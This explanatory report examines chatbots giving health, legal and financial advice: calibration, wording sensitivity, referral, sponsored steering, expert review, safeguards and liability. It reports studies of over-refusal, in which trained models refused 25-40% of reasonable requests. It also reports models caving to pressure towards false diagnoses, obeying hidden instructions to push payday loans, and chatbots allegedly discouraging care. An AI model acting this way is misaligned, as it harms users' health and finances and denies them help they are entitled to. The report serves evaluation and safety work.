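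Loss of accuracy is a better guide to harm than how often a model changes its diagnosis, because the first diagnosis may have been wrong. On exam-based cases, three rounds of pressure towards the closest false diagnosis lowered accuracy by 11 to 32 percentage points, and by about 12 points for each of the two newest models. Real conversations could give better or worse results, because the researchers had switched off the models' extended reasoning and the simulated patients used more medical language than most people would.

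Manoranjan and colleagues also describe Joe Riley, an elderly man with leukaemia whose case the New York Times reported. In 2025 an AI convinced him that he had a rare complication and that his oncologist's treatment would make it worse. His son consulted two doctors whose study the AI had cited, and both said the AI was wrong. Riley still refused treatment. By the time he agreed, it was too late, and he died of his cancer. One case cannot show how common this is, but it shows that access to experts may not protect someone who trusts a chatbot more.

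### Confidence that a layperson can read

Calibration is the match between how confident an answer sounds and how often such answers are right. One common measure, the expected calibration error (ECE), sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |average confidence − accuracy|

Suppose a chatbot sounds 90% sure of 60 answers and gets 70% of them right, and sounds 60% sure of another 40 and gets half of them right. The gaps between its confidence and its accuracy are 20 and 10 points. Weighting each gap by its share of the answers gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 10, or 16 points.

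*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that current models are overconfident on average. The models are most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. This is a bad pattern for advice given directly to users, because people most need a warning when the question is hard.

A model can contain useful information about its own reliability that never reaches the user. Steyvers and colleagues measured this with 301 participants and three models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. They compared the probability each model internally assigned to its answer with how likely people thought the answer was to be right after reading the model's explanation. They then measured how often a randomly chosen correct answer would get a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing would give 50%. The result was 75% to 78% for the models'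 internal probabilities and 59% to 60% for people reading the explanations.

Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Wording that expressed uncertainty helped more. When explanations began with phrases such as "I am not sure", people lowered their confidence accordingly. When the researchers analysed only the cases in which the phrase matched the model's internal probability, they found that people judged more accurately which answers were right.

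Their own answers did not improve, however, because they could know that an answer was doubtful without knowing the right one. For a user at home, an honest "I'm not sure" is therefore most useful when it comes with a way to find out, such as a test, a phone number or a person to see.

### The same advice however the user writes

Doctors can usually understand a message full of typing errors. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, tested whether models could too. They took 225 written cases, many from an online health forum, and changed features that should not affect the advice. They added typing errors and extra spaces to represent people with limited English or little experience of technology, and hesitant language to represent people with health anxiety. They then asked four models, including GPT-4, whether each patient could manage the problem at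 home.

Typing errors made this advice change about 7 percentage points more often, extra spaces 6, hesitant language 10 and colourful language 13. On this question, colourful language also led to about 6 percentage points more errors in which patients received too little care. With extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men.

The later comparison with physicians found that altered wording tended to make models recommend more unnecessary care. Both studies found that wording affects models too much, but they used different models, cases and scoring methods, so the direction of the error may depend on the model. In cases where most physicians kept the same recommendation, changes to tone and gender lowered Qwen2.5 32B's accuracy by 13 points on average and MedGemma's by 1.3.

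Neither study tested the newest models. Developers can check their own models by running each case several times in its original form, then in altered forms, and comparing the results. Without repeated runs, they could mistake a model's ordinary randomness for sensitivity to wording.

### Knowing when to refer, and saying so clearly

A chatbot can answer a message, ask for more information or send the person to someone else. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* tests these as competing choices based on the same evidence. This resembles an expert's job more closely than a test that allows only answers does.

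A referral is sometimes necessary because text alone can't settle the question, as when a nurse would need to look at a wound. *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026) tested seven models on helping patients care for a wound after an operation. The models often confirmed things they could not see ("Yes, that is tape") or told patients to continue before anyone had established that the previous step was complete. With only the conversation to go on, they made an error in 68% of responses. Adding the procedure and the patient's aftercare leaflet reduced this to 55%, but more of the errors then involved telling people to proceed too early. GPT-4o classified the errors, so the exact rates are uncertain.

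The person also has to notice the referral. Physicians reviewed ten answers in which GPT-5 had corrected a patient's false assumption. In three of them, the correction took up no more than 5% of the text, and the rest of the text answered the original question. Steyvers and colleagues' finding about length makes this more worrying, because a long answer may increase the patient's trust in the part they should ignore.

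An answer should put its most important sentence first, because a layperson may not be able to pick it out as an expert could. In the splinter case, the answer should begin "Don't try to remove it; go to an emergency department today" and then give the reason. Researchers could test clarity by taking the answer away and asking readers what they would do next and how soon.

### Whose interests does the advice serve?

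Professional advisers often have duties to their clients, though some break them. A chatbot may instead follow instructions from a company that earns money from advertisers. Google put ads in its AI summaries on desktop computers in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026.

After a mild prompt to favour sponsors, most of the 23 models in Wu, Liu and colleagues' *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026) recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. Maier, Sopa and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) with ten models whose weights anyone can download and two older OpenAI models. The downloadable models recommended the expensive flight 46.9% of the time, and the OpenAI models did so 53% of the time.

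The results were worse when the user was in financial trouble and the chatbot had hidden instructions to promote payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high cost. The two OpenAI models promoted these loans in all 200 trials, and the other ten models did so in 958 of 1,000. But GPT-4o promoted sponsored study tools in only 4% of replies to a maths problem that it could solve itself.

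The experiment shows what models will do when a company instructs them to, but not whether any company gives such instructions. Maier and colleagues counted promotions by searching for lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan", so a warning against these loans would also count as a promotion. They checked 30 replies and concluded that such miscounts were rare, but a check that small could miss a modest number of them.

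Users can reduce sponsored flight recommendations by asking for a neutral comparison table first, which cut them to 1% for the ten downloadable models and to zero for the OpenAI ones. A table works when the user knows there are options to compare. It would not help much if it listed only payday loans and the person needed a debt adviser.

Engagement can conflict with the user's interests even without a sponsor, although the evidence for this is weaker. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* gives the example of someone who fears they have caught HIV from a door handle. A skilled clinician would help the person discover that the feared outcome does not happen. A chatbot trained on ratings that reward pleasing answers might list unlikely ways it could happen and reassure them, which can strengthen the fear. This argument rests on clinical theory rather than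 a trial, but it shows how an answer can please the user and bring them back while still doing harm.

### Do experts really catch the errors?

The case for stricter standards assumes that experts are good at catching errors, but the 80% catch rate in the earlier example is hypothetical. If experts trust a tool too much and catch only 20% of its errors, a 5% error rate falls only to 4%. Some professionals fail to check at all, as did the lawyers who cited AI-invented cases in court filings.

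Experts can also reject good advice. Let e be the model's error rate, c the share of errors the expert catches and d the share of correct advice the expert wrongly discards. If wrongly discarding advice does as much harm as missing an error, the share of people who end up worse off is:

e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × d

If 5% of the model's advice is wrong and the expert catches 80% of those errors, checking helps only if the expert discards less than about 4.2% of the good advice. If the model's error rate is 1%, that limit drops to about 0.8%. A careless or prejudiced reviewer could make a very accurate model less safe. In practice the limits are probably higher, because an expert who discards good advice often replaces it with something else that works.

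There is some evidence that physicians are prejudiced against AI answers. In the study by Shekar and colleagues, six physicians who did not know the source rated GPT-3's answers about as highly as doctors' answers. Three other physicians, who did know the source, rated the AI's answers lower for accuracy, strength and completeness. Some of the gap may be because the two groups differed in how strictly they rated.

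*The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) found that clinicians' treatment decisions stayed fairly steady when researchers changed a patient's gender or style of writing, but changed when the clinicians read AI-written versions of the cases. The AI may have left out relevant details. If so, a doctor who checks only an AI's summary could approve bad advice because the details needed to spot the problem are missing.

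These findings weaken the claim that an expert's final check always makes advice much safer. They weaken the rest of the argument less, because experts do more than check advice. A doctor who is poor at spotting AI errors can still ask how fast a headache came on, examine a toe or call the patient the next day.

### When the properties conflict

Training a model to challenge users can make it less useful. Chen and colleagues further trained GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B on 300 illogical drug requests. GPT-4o mini then refused all 100 similar requests about cancer drugs, up from 12. But it also refused five of 20 reasonable requests, and Llama 3 8B refused eight. The researchers considered this a good balance because the models explained their refusals. For a layperson who cannot tell whether the explanation is right, refusing 25% to 40% of reasonable requests would be a serious fault. *Don't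 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) makes a similar point, that models answer ordinary questions worse when they check premises badly.

Most questions do not need such a correction, so even a low rate of false alarms can produce more unjustified challenges than justified ones. Suppose one question in 30 needs correcting, as in the Reddit data, and a chatbot challenges 90% of those and 5% of the others. In 3,000 questions, it would make 90 justified challenges and 145 unjustified ones, and users might soon start ignoring them all. MedRedFlag contains only questions that needed correcting, so a model could do well on it by challenging every question.

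A chatbot can admit that it doesn't know the cause of a symptom and still give a clear instruction if the next step is the same for each possible cause. It could tell the woman with the headache, "I can't tell whether this is a migraine or a bleed, so go to hospital now."

The hardest conflict is between protecting users and respecting their choices. Sambara and colleagues acknowledge that doubting what patients report can undermine their autonomy and trust, and that the doctors in the study's data may sometimes have been wrong. People with rare diseases often wait years for a diagnosis and learn to keep pressing their case. A model trained to resist every patient who says "doctors have dismissed me" would fail those who are right. A model should keep its view when someone only repeats a claim, but reconsider when they add a symptom or a test result.

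Separating facts from preferences also helps. A chatbot should not agree that a patient has a complication when the evidence is against it. But the patient decides whether to accept a treatment with severe side effects, and a chatbot can explain the likely consequences without pressing for one answer. Joe Riley was entitled to refuse treatment, but he refused it while believing something false about his illness.

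Some people will ignore a referral whatever the chatbot writes. The woman with the infected toe may have no transport, or may refuse to go. Withholding all help could lead her to dig for the splinter with an unclean needle, while giving full instructions could make staying at home seem safe. A reasonable compromise would be to repeat the recommendation, ask what is stopping her, and tell her how to avoid making the injury worse and which changes mean she must go immediately. Under MedRedFlag's scoring, that answer would pass as long as it did not explain how to remove the splinter.

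## Which safeguards can replace part of what the expert did?

Several safeguards can do part of the expert's job, but none does all of it. Disclaimers and source links cost little, but they leave the user to find the mistakes. Required questions could recover facts the user left out, and fixed rules could catch known dangers, though most of the evidence comes from written cases and simulated patients. A professional who watches or reviews the conversation can do the most, but few services could afford this for every user.

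### Disclaimers

A medical disclaimer tells users that the chatbot is not a doctor and that its answer does not replace medical advice. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) found that these disclaimers have almost disappeared from models' answers. They collected 500 questions that people often type into search engines, 100 each on symptoms, emergencies, medicines, mental health and test results. They asked 17 models from five companies each question three times.

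Disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers from 2022 models, 12.4% from 2023 models, 7.5% from 2024 models and 0.97% from 2025 models. The steady decline is partly due to which models the researchers tested. The 2022 figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Most of the 2024 figure comes from Gemini 1.5 Flash, which included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers, while the other 2024 models averaged about 1%.

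Even in 2022, AI answers often lacked disclaimers where a mistake could do the most harm. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7% of its answers about mental health, but in 13.7% of those about emergencies and 0.3% of those about medicines.

Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to consult a doctor as a disclaimer, so the decline in disclaimers does not mean that chatbots have stopped referring people to doctors. They also tested the models through developer interfaces, which omit the notice that products such as ChatGPT display below the conversation. They did not study users, so their results cannot show whether anyone heeded the disclaimers that have since disappeared.

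A disclaimer that appears below every answer cannot help people tell right answers from wrong ones, because it is identical for both. A chatbot that sends everyone to a doctor has the same weakness. Sharma and colleagues recommend adapting disclaimers to the seriousness of the case. That would be more informative, but a model that classifies an emergency as a minor problem would also show the wrong disclaimer.

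### Stronger warnings

More detailed warnings make people trust chatbots less without making them more certain about when to rely on them. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, randomly assigned 500 US adults to five groups. One group saw only the line "AI can make mistakes" below a simulated chatbot. The other four first read cards that each described a risk, gave an example from a health conversation and explained what was wrong with it. Some groups read about the general risks of language models and others about risks specific to health. Some also read about how the models work. Everyone then viewed the same five conversations.

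Average trust was 3.13 out of 5 with the standard line and 2.73 with the cards. Health-specific cards lowered trust more than general ones. Explaining how the models work made no clear difference. Participants' self-rated confidence in deciding when to use a chatbot for health questions averaged 3.97 with the standard line and 3.85 with the cards, which is not a significant difference.

People who knew more about AI were more confident in their decisions after reading the cards, while those who disliked analytical thinking were less confident. Zhou and colleagues ran 15 comparisons of this kind, so chance could explain one of them. The cards also shifted people's preference from chatbots towards web search for medical questions, but not for emotional companionship.

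Lower trust helps only if people reject a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones, which the experiment did not test. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them harmful, and a warning makes users ignore a fifth of all the answers at random. They would avoid 10 harmful answers but also ignore 190 good ones.

Participants also saw every card for at least five seconds and were asked for a response. Someone with chest pain would probably click past the card. The experiment had no group without a warning, so it cannot show whether "AI can make mistakes" has any effect.

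### Sources and refusals

A link to a source lets the user check a claim that an expert might otherwise have checked. This works only if the source exists and supports the claim, and the user reads it. Chatbots still invent some references and misuse real ones, and in Yun and Bickmore's survey, only a minority of chatbot users had checked the advice elsewhere.

Searching can still improve the answer. In the NOHARM tests, the clinical tools that search medical sources made the fewest potentially severe errors. But a chatbot cannot learn from a source what the user left out. If the woman with the sudden headache asks only which painkiller works best for a migraine, the chatbot could support every sentence of its answer with a reliable page about migraines and still not know that her headache was sudden.

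A chatbot can also refuse part of a request and refer the person to someone who can deal with it. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AMIE, a Google research chatbot that takes medical histories. Patients at a Boston clinic used AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment. It told them possible diagnoses and, on request, next steps to discuss with the doctor, but it was instructed to leave treatment decisions to the doctor.

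Of the 100 patients who completed a chat, 98 went to their appointment. One of the other two had recovered, and the other was outside Massachusetts, so state law did not allow her video visit. This is a very good result for a referral, but the patients had booked their appointments before they used the chatbot. Someone who is told only to "see a doctor" still has to find one, so a referral would do more of the expert's job if it came with a phone number or a bookable appointment.

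The models that Chen, Gao and colleagues trained to reject illogical drug requests also refused 25% to 40% of reasonable ones.

### Questions before advice

Developers can stop a chatbot from giving advice until it has asked about the case. AMIE works through five stages:

1. It asks for basic details and the main complaint.
2. It asks about symptoms and medical history, choosing each question to fill gaps in what it knows.
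3. It tests its list of possible diagnoses, summarises what it has understood and invites corrections.
4. It presents possible diagnoses.
5. It checks that the patient has understood and answers further questions.

The summary in the third stage lets a patient notice an error or add a fact before any advice appears. Similarly, a legal chatbot could ask every tenant about court papers, and a financial one could ask every saver about debts. In the scripted test by Bakshi and colleagues, asking clients to confirm a changed answer about risk removed most of the variation in the advice.

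AMIE's questions worked well. Its list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 88 of 98 cases (90%), and its first choice was right in 55 (56%). Physicians who read the chats found the questions about past illnesses inadequate in two cases, those about family history in four, and those about medicines in one.

However, further questions did not help in chats where AMIE's final list was wrong. In chats where the final list was right, the early lists were usually much better, and they improved as the chat went on. Part of this contrast is unavoidable, because the researchers grouped the chats by how they ended. But the model also became more confident over time whether it was right or wrong, so a chatbot that asks questions until its confidence is high could stop too early.

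Users also have to keep answering questions. In the Sichuan hospital trial, most patients sent only one message, while AMIE's patients received $25 to $50 and had an appointment to prepare for. Fewer than half of AMIE's patients felt it would keep their information confidential, so some people might withhold embarrassing facts.

### Red-flag rules and hybrid systems

A fixed rule can override a chatbot when a user reports a known danger sign. Separate software checks the conversation for combinations such as a severe headache that peaked within a minute, and replaces the model's reply with an instruction to go to hospital. The rule gives the same result every time, and outsiders can inspect it. Users also can't argue it out of giving emergency advice, as they have done with chatbots in simulated conversations.

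Rules catch only the dangers that their writers thought of and that the user mentions. A headache rule would not help the woman who typed "bad migraine" unless the chatbot also had to ask how the pain began. Bad rules can also cause errors, as the rule about thirsty children did in the Swedish symptom checker. OpenAI's crisis banner appeared erratically, so developers need to test the trigger as carefully as the message.

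The earlier example of 10,000 users shows when a rule is worth adding. The tool missed 10 emergencies and made 1,980 needless referrals. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a needless referral, the total harm is 2,980 units. Suppose a set of rules catches six of the missed emergencies but also sends 3% of the 7,920 correctly reassured users to a doctor. That adds about 238 needless referrals and lowers the total harm to about 2,618 units. If the rules wrongly referred more than about 7.6% of those users, they would do more harm than good.

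A hybrid system leaves the whole triage decision to a tested symptom checker. The chatbot turns the user's words into answers to the checker's questions, the checker chooses the level of care, and the chatbot explains the result. This could combine the strengths of both tools, because chatbots accept free text and the checker Ada helped people in the Berlin trial recognise when they could stay at home.

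The evidence is better for each part than for the combination. The chatbot that follows medical flowcharts did well only with simulated patients, and in the Berlin trial researchers entered the symptoms. A chatbot might make fewer entry mistakes than the physicians who tested the Swedish checker, or it might record "no fainting" because the user never mentioned it.

The chatbot should therefore ask again when an answer is missing, and show the user what it has entered. It should not be able to soften the checker's recommendation when explaining it. Even a reliable hybrid would answer only questions about where to seek care, and could not tell someone whether two medicines are safe together.

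### The AMIE clinic study

The most thorough safeguard in these studies was live supervision by a physician. In the AMIE study, which Brodeur and colleagues ran from April to November 2025 at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a physician watched each entire chat live through a shared screen, out of the patient's sight. The physician had to stop the chat if someone was in immediate danger, if the AI caused the patient serious distress, if the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to end it. Afterwards, the physician talked to the patient and corrected any errors.

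The physicians did not stop any of the 100 completed chats, but they made remarks to the patient in three. In one, the physician ruled out an emergency by asking about symptoms that AMIE had not asked about. In another, the physician clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. In the third, the physician corrected AMIE's false claim that a past operation was still to come.

Live Well News reports up to six of these remarks, compared with three in the preprint, and also mentions one made-up statement. Its article came out four days after Schaekermann (2026) announced in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* that the journal had published the study. The final paper may count the remarks differently from the preprint.

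The absence of safety stops is encouraging but does not rule out a meaningful risk. When an event does not occur in n independent cases, its true rate could be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, or 3% for 100 chats. The physicians could also have overlooked some errors.

The patients were safer to advise than the general public. The researchers excluded pregnant patients and those with mental health complaints. Clinic staff had also screened out anyone who needed emergency care, so the study could not test whether AMIE recognises emergencies. Patients also knew that a physician was watching, which may have changed what they wrote.

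The study compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with those of the patients' own clinicians, but it had no control group of patients who did not use AMIE. Physicians who did not know who had written each plan found no significant difference in safety, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians had the advantage of being able to examine the patient and read both the medical record and AMIE's transcript. The patients never saw AMIE's treatment plans, so a bad plan put no one at risk.

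### Reviewing advice without watching every chat

Live supervision is too expensive for a mass product. OpenAI says more than 40 million people ask ChatGPT about healthcare each day. Spending one minute on each person would take about 83,000 physicians working eight hours a day without a break.

Brodeur and colleagues describe several cheaper arrangements:

- Mo, a chatbot from the health company Alan, requires a physician to rate each of its replies within 15 minutes.
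- Hippocratic AI's agents hand over to nurses, but they do only low-risk work that involves no diagnosis.
- Staff monitor all the replies of Therabot, a mental health chatbot, and contact patients after an inappropriate one.
- In another version of AMIE, the chatbot only takes the history, then sends its suggested diagnoses and plan to a physician who decides what to tell the patient. Researchers have tested this version in simulated consultations.

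Brodeur and colleagues report that Mo and Therabot also needed few safety interventions. These results suggest that a reviewer would spend most of the time reading acceptable answers, which makes it hard to stay alert. They do not show what would happen without staff.

Services with less review have a weaker record. Babylon Health's symptom checker, which predates chatbots built on large language models, gave triage advice on its own. Brodeur and colleagues report that evaluations found its diagnostic accuracy varied, and that its autonomy raised concerns about misdiagnosis and harm. General chatbots are now by far the largest services of this kind, and nobody has measured how often their advice harms people.

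A professional on call reads only the conversations that the system flags. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's answers are harmful, and the system flags one conversation in ten for a nurse. If the flagged conversations contain 40% of the harmful answers and the nurse catches 80% of those, the rate of harmful answers falls from 5% to 3.4%. Reviewing every conversation would reduce it to 1%, but nurses would have to read ten times as many.

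How the system chooses what to flag therefore matters a great deal. It could use the model's own confidence, but in the AMIE study confidence did not predict whether the diagnosis was right. Steyvers and colleagues had found that models' internal probabilities were fairly informative, though on multiple-choice questions rather than real patients. Fixed triggers, such as chest pain, a baby, a new medicine or a court date, may be safer because they do not depend on the model detecting its own mistakes.

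Review also fails if the reviewer doesn't read the AI's output or misses its errors. Clinicians in the AMIE study filled in surveys about 60 visits. They had not had a chance to read the chat before 16 of the visits, and they found it helpful for preparing for 33 of the other 44. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) points to a growing body of research in which physicians frequently missed errors in AI-generated medical information. A service could measure how often its reviewers miss errors by slipping answers with known errors into their queue.

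Omissions are also harder to catch for a reviewer who sees only the transcript than for one who can speak to the patient. In the AMIE study, a physician ruled out an emergency by asking about symptoms. Reviewers therefore need a way to send questions back, even though this adds delay.

### Comparing cost, delay and errors caught

| Safeguard | Cost to run | Delay for the user | Errors it can catch | What it leaves undone |
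| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclaimer or warning | Almost none | Seconds | None by itself | Nearly everything |
| Sources beside answers | Low | Time to read them | False claims, if the user checks | Finding missing facts |
| Refusal with referral | Low, but the user may pay for a visit | Until someone is available | Advice that text alone cannot support | Help for people who cannot get an appointment |
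| Required questions | Low | Minutes | Advice based on missing facts | Judging the answers correctly |
| Red-flag rules | Low, plus needless referrals | Almost none | Known dangers that the user reports | Unusual or unreported dangers |
| Chatbot with a symptom checker | Moderate | Minutes | Inconsistent triage | Questions about treatment |
| Professional on call | Moderate | Minutes or more, in flagged cases | Errors in flagged conversations | Errors that nothing flags |
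| Review before sending | High | Minutes to hours | Errors visible in the transcript | Examining the person |
| Live supervision | Very high | Wait for a supervised session | Visible errors and missing facts | Examining the person |

For a free chatbot, required questions combined with red-flag rules look like the best value, because each makes up for a weakness in the other. The questions establish how quickly the headache came on, and a rule makes the chatbot act on the answer. A health service or insurer with fewer users could add a nurse on call. Human review takes time, though. Waiting an hour for a lawyer to approve a letter about damp does no harm, but an emergency instruction should reach the user at once, with any review afterwards.

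### Monitoring and independent testing

Monitoring after release finds errors that the other safeguards missed, though usually too late for the person who received the bad advice. A company can check samples of conversations, collect complaints and ask users what happened next. Automatic checks for factual errors, such as OpenAI's, don't track what users did with the answers.

The AMIE study is an example of closer follow-up. The researchers paused recruiting after the first ten patients to review all the data. Eight weeks after each visit, physicians read the patient's medical record to establish the final diagnosis. They also checked on the two people who missed their appointments and found neither had come to harm. A public chatbot rarely has access to such records, but it could ask permission to send a follow-up message a day later.

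Larger releases can rule out rarer harms. Showing that serious harm occurs in fewer than one in 10,000 conversations would take about 30,000 conversations with no serious harm, and follow-up good enough to detect it. A company could therefore expand access in stages and decide in advance what conditions must be met to continue.

Products also change while people are using them. After 50 patients, the AMIE researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because the chatbot had become slow. They expected a minimal loss of performance, but a public product would need a new test before anyone could rely on that expectation.

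Independent testers can ask each new version the same questions, which is how Sharma and colleagues found that disclaimers were disappearing. Testers need access to a product's rules and banners as well as its model, and enough notice to test an old version before the company withdraws it. They should also keep some cases secret, so that developers cannot train a model to pass them.

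## Who answers for harmful AI advice, and what do the rules require?

People who get bad advice from a doctor, lawyer or financial adviser can usually complain to a regulator and sue someone who has insurance. Chatbot users have much weaker protection. They can sue the company, but courts have barely begun to decide what the company owes its users. Most of the special rules for medical and financial advice do not currently apply to general chatbots, and a US court is considering whether the rules for legal advice do.

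### What a licence, a duty of care and insurance do

A licence lets a regulator check an adviser's training and stop a dangerous one from practising, which protects future clients. A client who has been harmed can sue for breach of the duty of care, which requires an adviser to show the skill of a reasonably competent member of the profession. The client must prove that the adviser fell short of this standard and so caused a loss. Insurance means there is money to pay the client. Solicitors in England must have it, but most US states let lawyers practise without it.

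The duty also covers questions the adviser should have asked. If the woman with the sudden headache told a doctor she had a bad migraine, the doctor could be negligent for not asking how quickly the pain began. If a chatbot didn't ask, its maker could argue that she left out the crucial fact. She would have to persuade a court that failing to ask made the chatbot defective, or that the company was careless to release it.

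| Protection | With a professional | With a general chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Licence | A regulator can suspend or withdraw it | There is none to withdraw |
| Duty of care | An established professional standard | Unsettled; users rely on general negligence and product law |
| Insurance | Often compulsory | No policy for the user's benefit; the company may be able to pay |
| Confidentiality | A professional duty | Mainly the company's privacy policy and general data law |

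HIPAA, the US health privacy law, does not typically apply to consumer products such as ChatGPT Health, according to *Health Care Without the Hospital* by the law firm Epstein Becker Green.

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Someone injured by a defective chatbot will have to prove that the defect caused the injury, but not that the company was careless. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, such as a saver's losses from buying the wrong fund.

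### Where information becomes advice

The law has long treated publishers more leniently than advisers. In 1991 a US appeals court ruled that the publisher of a mushroom encyclopaedia was not liable to two readers who relied on it, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The publisher knew nothing about either reader and had not advised them on a particular mushroom.

A chatbot can move from one role to the other within two messages, such as when a user asks about migraines and then mentions her own headache. Nobody at the company chose to take her on as a patient. Stored memories and medical records make the change easier, because the chatbot can use them to tailor its answer to a question that sounds general.

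Companies have more control over whether medical device rules apply to their products than over whether rules on practising law do. Software counts as a medical device mainly because of the purpose its maker gives it, whereas rules on practising law apply to what someone does for a client. OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT Health is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" therefore has legal value under device rules, even if users regularly ask it for diagnoses.

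### When software counts as a medical device

In the US, software is generally a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Congress exempted some software in 2016, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains the exemption in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it issued on 29 January to replace a version only three weeks old. The software must meet four conditions:

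- it does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace
- it displays or analyses medical information
- it makes recommendations to a health professional
- it lets that professional review the basis for them, rather than rely mainly on the software

The exemption thus requires an expert between the tool and the patient, so it can cover a tool that gives a doctor a list of treatment options but not one that advises the patient. For example, the FDA still counts a program that calculates insulin doses for a person with diabetes as a device.

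General chatbots escape regulation in other ways. Their makers can deny any medical purpose, and the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules against some low-risk software for patients. It also leaves alone low-risk "general wellness" products, such as those for fitness or sleep, under a policy it updated on 6 January. According to Becker's Hospital Review, Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said companies whose software is "simply providing information" could do so without FDA regulation.

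In *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies*, the law firm Honigman describes the January changes as more flexible in places but not a wholesale revision, disagreeing with some commentators who saw them as large-scale deregulation. The FDA also did not write the changes with chatbots in mind, and Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that neither document specifically mentions AI.

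In September, MedTech Dive reported that commercial chatbots remained outside the FDA's remit. A health department spokesperson told the publication that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with some AI, but none that used generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. This seems to conflict with a June announcement by UpDoc, a company that makes AI agents for clinicians to use with patients. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, UpDoc said it had clearance for the first device software to use language models with patients, and its clearance letter dates from December 2025. The spokesperson and UpDoc may have different views of which part of the product the FDA cleared.

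The FDA is now considering rules for devices that use generative AI. In a discussion paper published in August, it proposed judging risk by how strongly the software directs or takes action and how much harm a wrong output could do. Telling someone with chest pain to stay at home would presumably rank as high risk. The FDA also suggested testing competence in a way loosely modelled on how physicians are trained and assessed. But Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA paper leaves open which generative AI functions count as devices, so it does not settle the status of ChatGPT. The FDA also states that the paper changes no policy, and Covington expects formal guidance to take months or years.

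The EU and UK definitions also depend on the maker's intended purpose. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually falls into class IIa or higher, so an outside body must assess it. Great Britain still uses older rules, under which many such programs can go into class I, the lowest, where makers largely certify their own products.

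Under these definitions, a symptom checker sold for triage has to meet device rules in Europe, while a general chatbot that answers the same question may not, although far more people use the chatbot. A company that tested its chatbot thoroughly for triage and advertised the results could bring itself under the rules, which gives companies a reason to avoid medical claims. *AI in Medicine* (2026), from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard, argues that "if OpenAI wants to play doctor, it has to play by the rules".

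### Patients who are suing OpenAI

Two lawsuits filed in California in 2026 ask courts to assign responsibility for harmful AI advice, which regulators have not done. In one, filed in May, the family of Samuel Nelson, a college student who died of an overdose, sued OpenAI. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026), the complaint alleges that ChatGPT recommended combining Xanax with kratom, a herbal drug, and suggested he could add Benadryl. OpenAI replied that the version he used was no longer available and that ChatGPT "is not a substitute for medical or mental health care".

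In July, Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI over a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. He says ChatGPT attributed his symptoms to something else for six weeks. *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, a press release from his lawyers at Tech Justice Law, accuses ChatGPT of discouraging him from going to hospital and appealing to his faith to win his trust. The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice* says this was reportedly the first claim that a general chatbot gave harmful medical advice, though the Nelson family had made a similar claim two months earlier.

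Both complaints give only one side's account, and both concern GPT-4o, an older model. One of Winters' lawyers said that a physician who gave such advice would be guilty of malpractice, but ChatGPT is not a physician, so malpractice law doesn't fit. The plaintiffs therefore make other claims. The Nelson family alleges that the product was defectively designed and carried inadequate warnings, and that the company was negligent. Both suits also allege that OpenAI practised medicine without a licence.

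The plaintiffs will still have to prove that the advice caused the harm. Chat logs could make this easier than in many medical cases, because they record exactly what the chatbot advised and when. They also show what the user didn't tell the chatbot.

### Practising law without a licence

US states generally allow only lawyers to give legal advice on someone's own case. The Illinois Supreme Court explained why in 1841, when it refused to accept a document signed by a litigant's unlicensed agent. It held that the law restricted representation to protect the litigant "against the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) adds that lawyers later faced competition from corporations doing legal work. Illinois banned corporations from providing legal services in 1917.

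In England and Wales, only certain tasks, such as conducting a court case for someone else, require authorisation. Anyone can give most kinds of legal advice, though immigration advice is an exception. A chatbot that helps an English tenant with a deposit therefore breaks no licensing rule, but the tenant has no professional regulator to complain to.

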